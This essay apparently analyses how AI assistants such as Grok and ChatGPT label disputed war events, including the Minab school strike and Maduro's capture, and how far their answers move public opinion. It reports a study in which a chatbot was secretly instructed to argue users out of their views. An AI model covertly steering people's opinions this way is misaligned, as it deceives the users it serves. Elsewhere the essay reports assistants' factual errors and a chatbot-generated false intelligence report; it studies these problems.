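Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. Using another AI model, GPT-4.1, the lab flagged nearly 130,000 of them as being about the conflict. Euronews (2025) reported that around a third of these answered requests to verify claims, but the lab's own figure for posts about misinformation and verification is nearly 50%.

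The lab looked most closely at an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first, 31% of the replies described the video as showing real damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% described the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. After X displayed a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate, Grok's replies cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few still treated the video as real.

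Accurate news could also lead to a wrong answer. In several replies, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, citing reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. The reports were real, but they showed only that the video was plausible. Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. The lab checked more than 170 replies, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim.

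These counts cover particular posts, and the lab did not estimate how often Grok was right about the war overall. There is even less evidence about other assistants. Reporters at NPR, the American public broadcaster, tried similar questions on three of them for *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one image did not come from the current conflict, but linked it to the wrong military operations. Claude answered that it could not authenticate the material.

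### When assistants denied real events

Grok's replies also dismissed genuine material as old or fake. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, describes two cases from 2025 in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. In July, Grok's replies misidentified an Associated Press photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as a picture of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. In August, they misidentified an Agence France-Presse photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza as one taken in Yemen in 2018. People then publicly accused a French lawmaker who had shared the second photograph of spreading disinformation.

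Other assistants made this kind of mistake on 3 January 2026, when the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same question about the news. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's answer, which began "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Gemini got it right.

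One of the denials described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which suggests that it relied on old information instead of that morning's reports. A single question is a small test, but the four assistants split two to two on whether the invasion had happened, even though it was not an obscure event.

Mistakes like these matter more if people often doubt true claims, as X users apparently do. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and rated 51.4% of those "true".

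That figure measures Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge the posts behind 600 of the requests. When Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They also cite an earlier study of 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so many of these posts must have been hard to judge.

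Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. Just 3.3% of the X posts that users had asked about displayed the kind of note that helped with the airport video.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times headline in the first section, which did not name the attacker, was about this strike. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group Airwars says it has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the toll between 157 and 168.

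ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* describes two false claims that spread in the following days. One was that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. The other, often supported with unrelated material, was that a misfired Iranian missile had hit the school.

Grok's replies repeatedly supported the first claim. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, collected its answers about one widely shared video. Within about a day they had placed it in three countries:

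| Where and when, according to Grok | Event | Support offered in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Peshawar, Pakistan, 2014 | Taliban attack on a school | News coverage from 2014, and supposedly matching details such as a silver car |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | Islamic State attack on a girls' school | The news from Iran came only from Iranian state media |
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | The strike of 28 February | Reports from the Spanish news agency EFE, Iran's state broadcaster and others |

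One Grok reply about Peshawar linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user objected, Grok replied that the two matched and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school." The journalist Nilo Tabrizy had already posted the building's exact location in Minab on 28 February, so good evidence was public on the first day.

The wrong answers misplaced a video and denied that anything had happened in Minab. What happened is the most basic of the four questions in the first section, so readers who believed these answers had no reason to ask who fired the missile or whether the strike was a crime.

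RTÉ's reporting suggests that Grok's Kabul answer may have come from posts on X, which Grok uses to answer questions. Some X users were already claiming that the strike had never occurred and that the footage was propaganda against the United States and Israel, though the match alone doesn't prove that Grok picked up their story. The German broadcaster DW also reported the Peshawar error. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* adds that when users asked about photographs of freshly dug graves in Minab, Grok sometimes said the graves were in Jakarta, Indonesia, and at other times gave a different explanation.

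Grok also appears to have passed on correct information. ASL19 publishes Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that began verifying footage from the school within hours. Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh 3 times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February and 214 times on 1 March. By 8 April, when a ceasefire took effect, the total had reached 560, in 17 languages, and the Minab strike was the most common subject. Some people who had probably never heard of Factnameh therefore received its findings in their own language on the day of the strike.

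The numbers are small compared with Grok's total use. RTÉ found about 1.8 million mentions of Grok on X on 28 February, up from a daily average of 1.27 million, which works out to roughly one reply citing Factnameh per 12,000 mentions. The comparison is crude because many of those posts were unrelated to Minab. ASL19 also has an interest in showing that assistants use its work, and it did not report how many of the 560 replies were accurate.

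The errors are also selected examples. These accounts don't include a count of all Grok's replies about the school, so we can't tell whether a typical user got a correct answer. They do show that, on the same day, Grok told some users that the strike was real and others that it was a hoax. The previous section explains why answers to similar questions can differ this much.

Grok repeated one error even after it was pointed to a correction. After an Israeli strike on oil depots, burning fuel ran along a boulevard in Tehran, and Grok's replies misidentified a real video of it as a 2017 wildfire in California. According to RTÉ, users attached a Community Note to Grok's answer and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. X's head of product then told Grok to revise its answer in light of the note, but its next reply repeated the claim. A few days before these strikes, Elon Musk, who owns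 X, had encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

### Who hit the school

The evidence that the United States hit the school is now very strong, although the American government has not admitted it. In early March, President Trump blamed Iran. The Jerusalem Post reports that after American media linked a Tomahawk missile to a strike on the neighbouring base, he said he had not seen evidence of this and claimed that Iran also had Tomahawks.

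On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described the preliminary findings of an American military investigation, which held the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported the same conclusion and supported it with satellite images and verified videos, which indicated that a precision strike had hit the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base. One video showed a Tomahawk missile striking the base itself.

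Accounts differ slightly on how soon the military knew. Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) cites an American official who said the military knew from the start that it had carried out strikes nearby, but needed time to verify that a school had been hit. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. It also cites Bloomberg's October report that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

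An assistant could not have known all this on 1 March. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, the American military said it was looking into the matter, and Israel's military said it knew of no operations there. An accurate answer would have said that the school had been hit and reported those three positions. Ten days later, it would also have included the preliminary finding against the United States.

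It isn't clear whether Grok's answers followed that course. Minab is the best-documented case of an assistant handling a disputed military event, but the errors that Chandra, RTÉ and ASL19 collected about it concern where and when the footage was filmed. They provide good evidence on whether Grok recognised the event. They provide very little on who Grok said had fired the missile, or whether it called the strike an accident or a war crime.

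### Models with only the news of the day

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study of the same war, comes closer to testing how models interpret events before the outcome is known. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each one, they gave five models news articles from before that moment and asked for an analysis and a probability. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, and the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi. None of the models had learned about the war in training. The pool of articles grew from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last, and the researchers left conflicting reports in.

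They asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They scored the answers with the formula

score = 1 − average |*p* − *y*|

where *p* is the model's probability and *y* is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if not. A model that gave 80% to something that happened would score 0.8 on that question, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.5 overall.

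The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic questions (0.79) and worst on whether the war would spread and what political leaders would do (0.67 for each). The average is hard to interpret without knowing how a simple rule would have done. If most of the events happened, a model that always predicted escalation could have scored well without much understanding.

Li and colleagues also asked five open questions at every moment, so that they could follow how the models' accounts changed. One was how and when the conflict would end:

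| Period | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February | Tactical de-escalation in 1–4 weeks | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | A decisive 2–4 weeks |
| 1–3 March | Forced, informal pause in 1–3 weeks | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks | Intense combat ends in 4–8 weeks |
| 6 March | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks | Hostilities end in 3–6 months |

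Before the first strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick resolution and mostly described the American build-up as pressure for a deal. By 6 March they were predicting an indirect ceasefire that both sides would accept out of exhaustion. The ceasefire took effect on 8 April, less than six weeks into the war. The models' later accounts were gloomier but not clearly more accurate. Claude's first range included the ceasefire date, while Gemini's last forecast put the end of hostilities much later.

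The models' answers about whether the conflict would become a global war are more relevant to labels. At first, the models used "global war" to mean direct fighting between major powers and rated it unlikely. After attacks on energy facilities and shipping, they still didn't predict such a war, but they began to describe the conflict in broader terms, and Gemini predicted a "Globalized Regional War". These answers stretched the category to include economic damage, although the major powers had not started fighting each other. If an assistant did this in an ordinary conversation, a reader might notice the word "globalized" and miss the change of meaning.

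Some later information may have got past the barrier. One of Claude's answers for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. The researchers also summarised the models' changing accounts by hand. They supplied a large set of articles, mostly from established news organisations, so the models did not have to find sources themselves. Grok's replies about Minab show how much can go wrong when a model does.

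### Tests with false claims

From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested assistants on claims that its reporters were about to debunk. Just before publishing an article, a reporter asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, and Full Fact repeated the question after publication. In the first five months it found 39 major errors, 33 before the article on the claim appeared and 6 afterwards.

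Several examples concerned the war. Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and ChatGPT presented a video game clip as footage of Israeli missile defences. After Full Fact published its articles online, the assistants often gave corrected answers that cited them. But Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

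Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces. OpenAI objected that this was not the normal ChatGPT experience, and that giving the model links to posts instead of the images affected the results. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted the company, by which time the fact-checks were probably online. The trial is better evidence of how assistants fail before anyone has published a correction than of how often they fail.

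*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard with a clearer design. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two English questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. In mid-July 2026 they asked all 30 questions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which all had web access. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

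About three-quarters of the answers passed. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false. This is encouraging because it shows that an assistant can reject a user's account of who carried out an attack.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. Even by this generous standard, the search engines let false stories go unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use, which is a fair objection to treating the 75% as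 an everyday accuracy rate.

NewsGuard's 2025 results, described in the previous section, were worse. The two tests used different false stories and different sets of chatbots, so comparing them can't show how much assistants have improved, but the older results should not be used to describe how assistants perform now.

Chatbots may do worse when users push back. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* tested nine versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI on 90 conversations about conflicts and found failure rates from 6% to 47%. When international courts had already assigned responsibility and the user demanded "balance", five of the nine failed at least 80% of the time. NPR's researchers asked each question once and did not push back on the answer.

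### What a good score leaves open

All 15 stories in the NPR test were false, but a test needs true claims as well to distinguish good judgement from blanket suspicion. An assistant that answered "no, that didn't happen" to everything would have been right every time. It would also have told people that the United States had not captured Maduro and that nobody had bombed a school in Minab. If the posts that users doubt on X are true about as often as Grok judges them to be, the same assistant would be wrong about roughly half of them.

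Answers about ambiguous events are also harder to score, because at first there may be no right verdict. A useful answer would separate what is known from what each side claims, and change as evidence arrives. Fact-checkers choose claims they can settle, so their tests rarely measure whether assistants do this. Grok's replies about General Qaani are among the few recorded examples of an assistant consistently declining to go beyond the evidence.

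Grok's public replies also can't show what other assistants tell people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Almost 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread, so Grok usually starts from a post that has already made a claim about the event. Someone who opens ChatGPT can ask what happened without supplying anyone's version. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something, and 9.5% of the exchanges touched on war. The sample also predates the wars with Iran, and people may use Grok differently in a crisis.

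The most useful missing evidence is an hour-by-hour record of what several assistants answered while an event was in dispute. The first reports of the military's preliminary finding on Minab came 11 days after the strike. None of these studies tracked what ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude told people during that time about who had hit the school.

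## How many people ask assistants, and how far the answers move them

An assistant's answer can change public opinion only if enough people read it and change their views as a result. Surveys show fairly well how many people use chatbots for news in an ordinary week, and several experiments have measured how far a conversation can change someone's views. No study has measured both during a military crisis, so a national estimate has to combine figures from different settings.

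### Who gets news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its annual Digital News Report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the 2026 survey, 10% of respondents had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% said AI was their main source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) breaks the figure down by age, and Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, gives it for several countries:

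| Group | Used a chatbot for news in the past week |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 10% |
| Aged 18–24 | 17% |
| Aged 25–34 | 15% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| South Korea | 14% |
| Greece | 12% |
| United States | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 4% |

Use didn't grow in Britain or the United States over the year. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe.

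People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely. Weekly use was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. It was also above average among people who described themselves as very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), probably because they are more interested in news. Many of these users will have seen an event labeled on television or social media before they ask a chatbot about it, and those with strong political views may be harder to persuade.

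The most common use of assistants for news in 33 of 45 markets was asking a follow-up question about a story, which suggests that users had first seen the story elsewhere. In Taiwan and South Korea the most common use was getting the latest news, so an assistant is more likely to supply the first label that users see for an event there.

About 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. In Britain, only 6% of people trust chatbots' answers. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. The survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether people who distrust chatbots avoid them. Fewer than half of users express trust, so many people read answers they have doubts about.

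According to Tobitt, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The proportion was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. If these answers are accurate, more than half of these users usually see only the assistant's wording, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. Among all respondents, 4% regularly click through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine, but this gap mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots.

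### How use might change in a crisis

These figures describe ordinary weeks. The survey was done in January and February 2026, before most of the war on Iran, and covered news in general, so a person who asked a chatbot about football results that week may count as a user. The share of adults who would ask about a particular explosion on the day it happened could be much lower than 10%, or higher if a crisis drew in people who don't normally use chatbots for news.

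The best sign of a surge is RTÉ's count of mentions of Grok on X, described in the previous section. Mentions were about 40% above their daily average on 28 February, the day the war began. But RTÉ counted posts rather than people, and Grok is only one assistant.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran their own chatbot platform and found that the war in Iran came up in 0.7% of their American participants' conversations. They paid people to have ten conversations a week, so each participant averaged one conversation about the war every 14 weeks. The platform opened in June, more than two months after the ceasefire, so the figure would presumably have been higher in March. It still suggests that even a major war takes up little of what people discuss with assistants once the first shock has passed.

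### Search pages and public replies

Many people read an assistant's words without opening a chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute's podcast about the survey, *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), the 10% covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini but not the AI summaries on search pages. Far more people use search engines than chatbots, so these summaries could reach a larger audience.

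Google switches off its AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly about breaking stories, and shows links to news articles instead. In screenshots in the Reuters Institute's chapter, British users got no overview when they searched for the latest news on the Iran war, but did get one for background questions about it. An overview is therefore more likely to influence how people understand an event on the second or third day than on the first morning.

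In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Summaries affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle.

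The effect on support for policies was less consistent. Summaries about harms moved it by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits had no detectable effect. Summaries about benefits worked best on people who knew little about the topic or had more trust in AI. The same pattern may hold for military incidents, since nearly everyone knows little about one on its first day. These results are the closest evidence on how people respond to a frame they come across in passing, although the summaries gave reasons and not just a label, and participants read them on a page a researcher had chosen.

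*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries often had less political bias than the articles they came from, especially for international affairs. But 6% of politically neutral articles from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning summaries, and 9% of those from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning ones.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often a summary changes the tone of its source, for example from positive to neutral or from neutral to negative. Most of the models tested did this in about 15% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. The models are old and the texts were media interviews and product reviews, so the rate for current assistants summarising war news could be quite different.

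Grok's replies on X also reach people who didn't ask for them, because anyone who reads the thread can see them. According to Tobitt, 11% of people use X for news. The fake airport video from June 2025 had millions of views but only a few hundred replies from Grok, so readers probably far outnumbered the people who asked. It is unknown how many of the viewers scrolled down to a Grok reply.

### When the person asking is an official

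An assistant can also affect a crisis without reaching the public. In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a false intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

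In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other report. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. The operation stopped only when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence.

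CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", a personal judgement that is hard to check. The chatbot had classified material to work with, so this was probably not an ordinary session with a consumer product.

Even so, one wrong answer to one analyst came closer to causing a confrontation than wrong answers to ordinary users are known to have come. The error could also have reached the public. If American troops had boarded the ship, Washington would probably have cited nuclear cargo as the reason. Newspapers would have reported that explanation, and public assistants would have found it in their searches. In Entman's cascade model from the first section, the mistake would have entered at the top. A reporter on a deadline could also pass on an assistant's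 error, and readers might never learn that an assistant was involved.

### A chatbot conversation about defence spending

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the closest direct evidence on whether a chatbot's framing can change views on a military question, in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. In July and September 2024, they asked Americans how much the government should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 (substantially less) to 8 (substantially more). Each person then talked to one of three randomly assigned chatbots and answered again.

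One chatbot favoured cuts and talked about waste, deficits and the needs of schools and hospitals. Another favoured increases and presented a strong defence as good for economic stability. The third gave balanced information. Wise and colleagues designed all three to use the same accurate facts and differ only in their appeal to values. They analysed the 336 people who had at least six exchanges with their chatbot and finished the survey.

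Average support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points after the conversation with the chatbot that favoured cuts and rose by 0.18 after the one with the chatbot that favoured increases. It also fell by 0.25 after the conversation with the neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral conversation, the chatbot that favoured increases raised support by 0.43 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The one that favoured cuts lowered it by only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Most of the apparent effect of the chatbot that favoured cuts may therefore come from having people think about the budget.

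Wise and colleagues also argue that some people reacted against a chatbot that challenged their values. Their figures by political group are:

| | Chatbot for cuts | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot for increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 34% raised, 23% lowered | 26% raised, 17% lowered | 48% raised, 12% lowered |
| Moderates | 17% raised, 44% lowered | 32% raised, 11% lowered | 40% raised, 30% lowered |
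| Liberals | 11% raised, 35% lowered | 13% raised, 13% lowered | 37% raised, 11% lowered |

The evidence for a backlash is weak. About a third of conservatives raised their preferred spending after talking to the chatbot that favored cuts, but a quarter did so after talking to the neutral one. With 35 people in each group, the difference is three people. Wise and colleagues say that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that favored increases, but most of them just kept the same answer. Only 11% of liberals lowered their preferred spending, slightly fewer than with the neutral chatbot.

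The figures in the table are also rough. With the neutral chatbot, the average preference fell even though more people raised their preference (24) than lowered it (17), so those who lowered it must have moved further on average.

The experiment also combined framing with persuasion, although it aimed to test framing. Two of the chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince the user" and gave arguments over at least six exchanges. The effect of 0.43 is about 6% of the scale's length. This is similar to the second section's upper estimate for a label without AI (half a point on a ten-point scale), but it took a whole conversation to produce.

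### Why an argument moves people more than a passing word

Velez and colleagues compared a brief mention with an open argument, using people from the same pool. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

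| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range consistent with the data | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the relevant text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

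Part of the reason is that the chatbot often had no opening to make its covert argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the platform to create more openings.

The rarity of these encounters only partly explains the small effect. Among people who met the argument because of the instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often but moved no further. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

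*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the open conversation was so effective. AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. Champion debaters who had researched the topics in advance raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

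The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false.

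An assistant that calls an explosion an "attack" makes one claim, without the dozens of supporting facts that make a long conversation persuasive. In the first hours after the explosion, it may have few facts to add unless it invents some. The experiments on open persuasion therefore probably overstate how much a label can persuade people.

The covert experiment, though, may understate the effect of a label. Velez's chatbot slipped a remark about basic income into conversations about something else, whereas a person who asks what happened at a port wants to know what to call it. That person also has little reason to be wary, but this may not matter much, since the open conversation about basic income worked even though people knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A reasonable guess is that the effect of a label lies between the two results and closer to the covert one.

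Older media can be as persuasive as chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos. On immigration, a conversation with a chatbot moved people about as far as a three-minute film of a teacher explaining his views. In a second experiment, chatbots did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive. But people who don't ask an assistant about a crisis will often watch television instead, which may move them just as much.

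### From individual answers to public opinion

Chen and colleagues stress that persuasion has two steps. A person has to receive a message and then accept it, and most experiments test only the second. The same idea gives a simple formula for the effect of assistants on a whole country after an ambiguous event:

change in public support = share who ask × share of those given a label they would not otherwise have met × effect of that label × share of the effect that lasts

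The second term is included because an assistant adds little if it uses the same word as every front page. The last term depends on when the government decides. In a side test, Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on views of social media had fallen to 60% of its original size after three weeks. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. If a government responds within a day, nearly all of the effect may remain.

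The two cases below are illustrations and not forecasts:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ask an assistant about the event | 2% | 20% |
| Of those, given a label they would not otherwise have met | 10% | 50% |
| Effect of the label on support for force | 2 points | 15 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts until the decision | 50% | 100% |
| **Change in public support** | **0.002 points** | **1.5 points** |

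In the low case, half of Britain's weekly users ask about the event. In the high case, the share who ask is double the global weekly figure. The 2-point effect is roughly the effect the covert argument had on people who encountered it, and 15 points is about how much the "terror" label raised strong support for force among Israeli centrists. The 10% and 50% used for the second term are close to guesses. The 10% is a little below the rate at which older models changed the tone of a text, and the 50% matches the split among four assistants on whether the United States had invaded Venezuela.

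In a country with 40 million adults, the low case would change the minds of about 800 people and the high case 600,000. Intermediate values, such as 5%, 25%, 5 points and 75%, give a shift of about 0.05 points, or 19,000 people. The high case requires every term to be high at once, and it assumes everybody responds as strongly as the most responsive group in one survey. Even its 1.5-point shift would be hard to detect in an opinion poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points.

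The estimate would improve most if somebody recorded what assistants answered during a crisis and compared it with what the same users saw elsewhere. Surveys already track how many people use chatbots, and experiments give at least a rough range for how large the effects are and how long they last.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying averages works only if the terms are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Suppose that half of the people who ask have firm views and don't move, while the other half move by 10 points, so the average effect is 5. If 20% of those who ask get a new label, split equally between the two groups, average support among everyone who asks rises by 1 point. If four fifths of the new labels go to people with firm views, it rises by only 0.4. Chatbot users are more interested in news and more often at the political extremes than other people, so the formula may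 overstate the effect.

Friends and relatives are also likely to ask people who follow the news closely, and some of those people will post the assistant's answer online. If everyone who received a new label passed it on to two others, and it moved each of them half as much, the total effect would double. The high case would then be 3 points, but the low case would still be negligible.

An average can also hide the danger of many people getting the same error at once. If assistants gave a wrong label to 10% of users in every crisis, the average over ten crises would be the same as if they gave it to all users in one crisis and none in the other nine. In the second pattern, though, the error would reach ten times as many users at once, perhaps while a government was deciding whether to retaliate. Assistants that share sources, as described in the fourth section, make this pattern more likely.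 If every user in the high case received the same new label, support would change by 3 points instead of 1.5, before anyone passed the label on.

Party leaders and governments usually have much more influence than this because nearly everybody hears them. A presidential statement that reached 80% of adults and moved them by 3 points would raise support by 2.4 points, more than the high case. Assistants would then quote the statement to anyone who asked. The formula counts that as no effect, since those people would have heard the president's label anyway, but hearing it again from an assistant might make them more confident in it.

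## A Taiwan case and a Baltic case worked through

People can disagree about an event's label for different reasons. When Chinese coast guard ships patrol east of Taiwan, Taipei publishes their positions and Beijing publishes video of them, so most of the facts are visible and the dispute is about what to call the patrols. When a cable breaks on the bed of the Baltic Sea, everyone agrees that it broke, but the right label depends on who broke it and why, and investigators and courts may need months to find out. The main risk is that an AI assistant will make coercion sound routine in the Taiwan case and call an accident an attack in the Baltic case.

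### The patrols east of Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's government rejects the claim. On 6 June 2026 Chinese state media announced a "special maritime traffic law-enforcement operation" in the waters east of the island. Japan and the Philippines had just agreed to hold talks on their maritime boundary, which Beijing saw as an infringement of its rights. *Taiwan underscores maritime rights* (Chen, Yao and Khan, 2026) reports that China's transport ministry organised the operation. Taiwan's coast guard called it "gray zone" pressure, meaning coercion that falls short of what would clearly count as war.

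The next day the two coast guards argued by radio. gCaptain's *Taiwan Coast Guard 'Expels' Chinese Ships From Restricted Waters* (2026), a Reuters report on a shipping news site, quotes a Chinese officer who said "These are waters under Chinese jurisdiction" and told the Taiwanese ships not to interfere. A Taiwanese officer replied that China had no sovereign rights east of Taiwan. Taipei then said it had "expelled" four Chinese ships from restricted waters. "Expelled" is also a label, since ships leaving at the end of a patrol look much like ships being driven away.

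The situation also changed during the day. The article by Chen and colleagues first reports that the Chinese ships did not enter restricted waters and, a few lines later, that they entered them in the afternoon. An assistant could quote the first sentence word for word and give a wrong answer.

Blanchard (2026) reports in *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships* that within days Chinese ships were asking commercial vessels where they had come from and where they were going. Beijing had called the operation "special" four weeks earlier, but by 4 July it was calling the patrols "routine", as Shi (2026) reports in *Beijing sends new coastguard force into waters east of Taiwan*.

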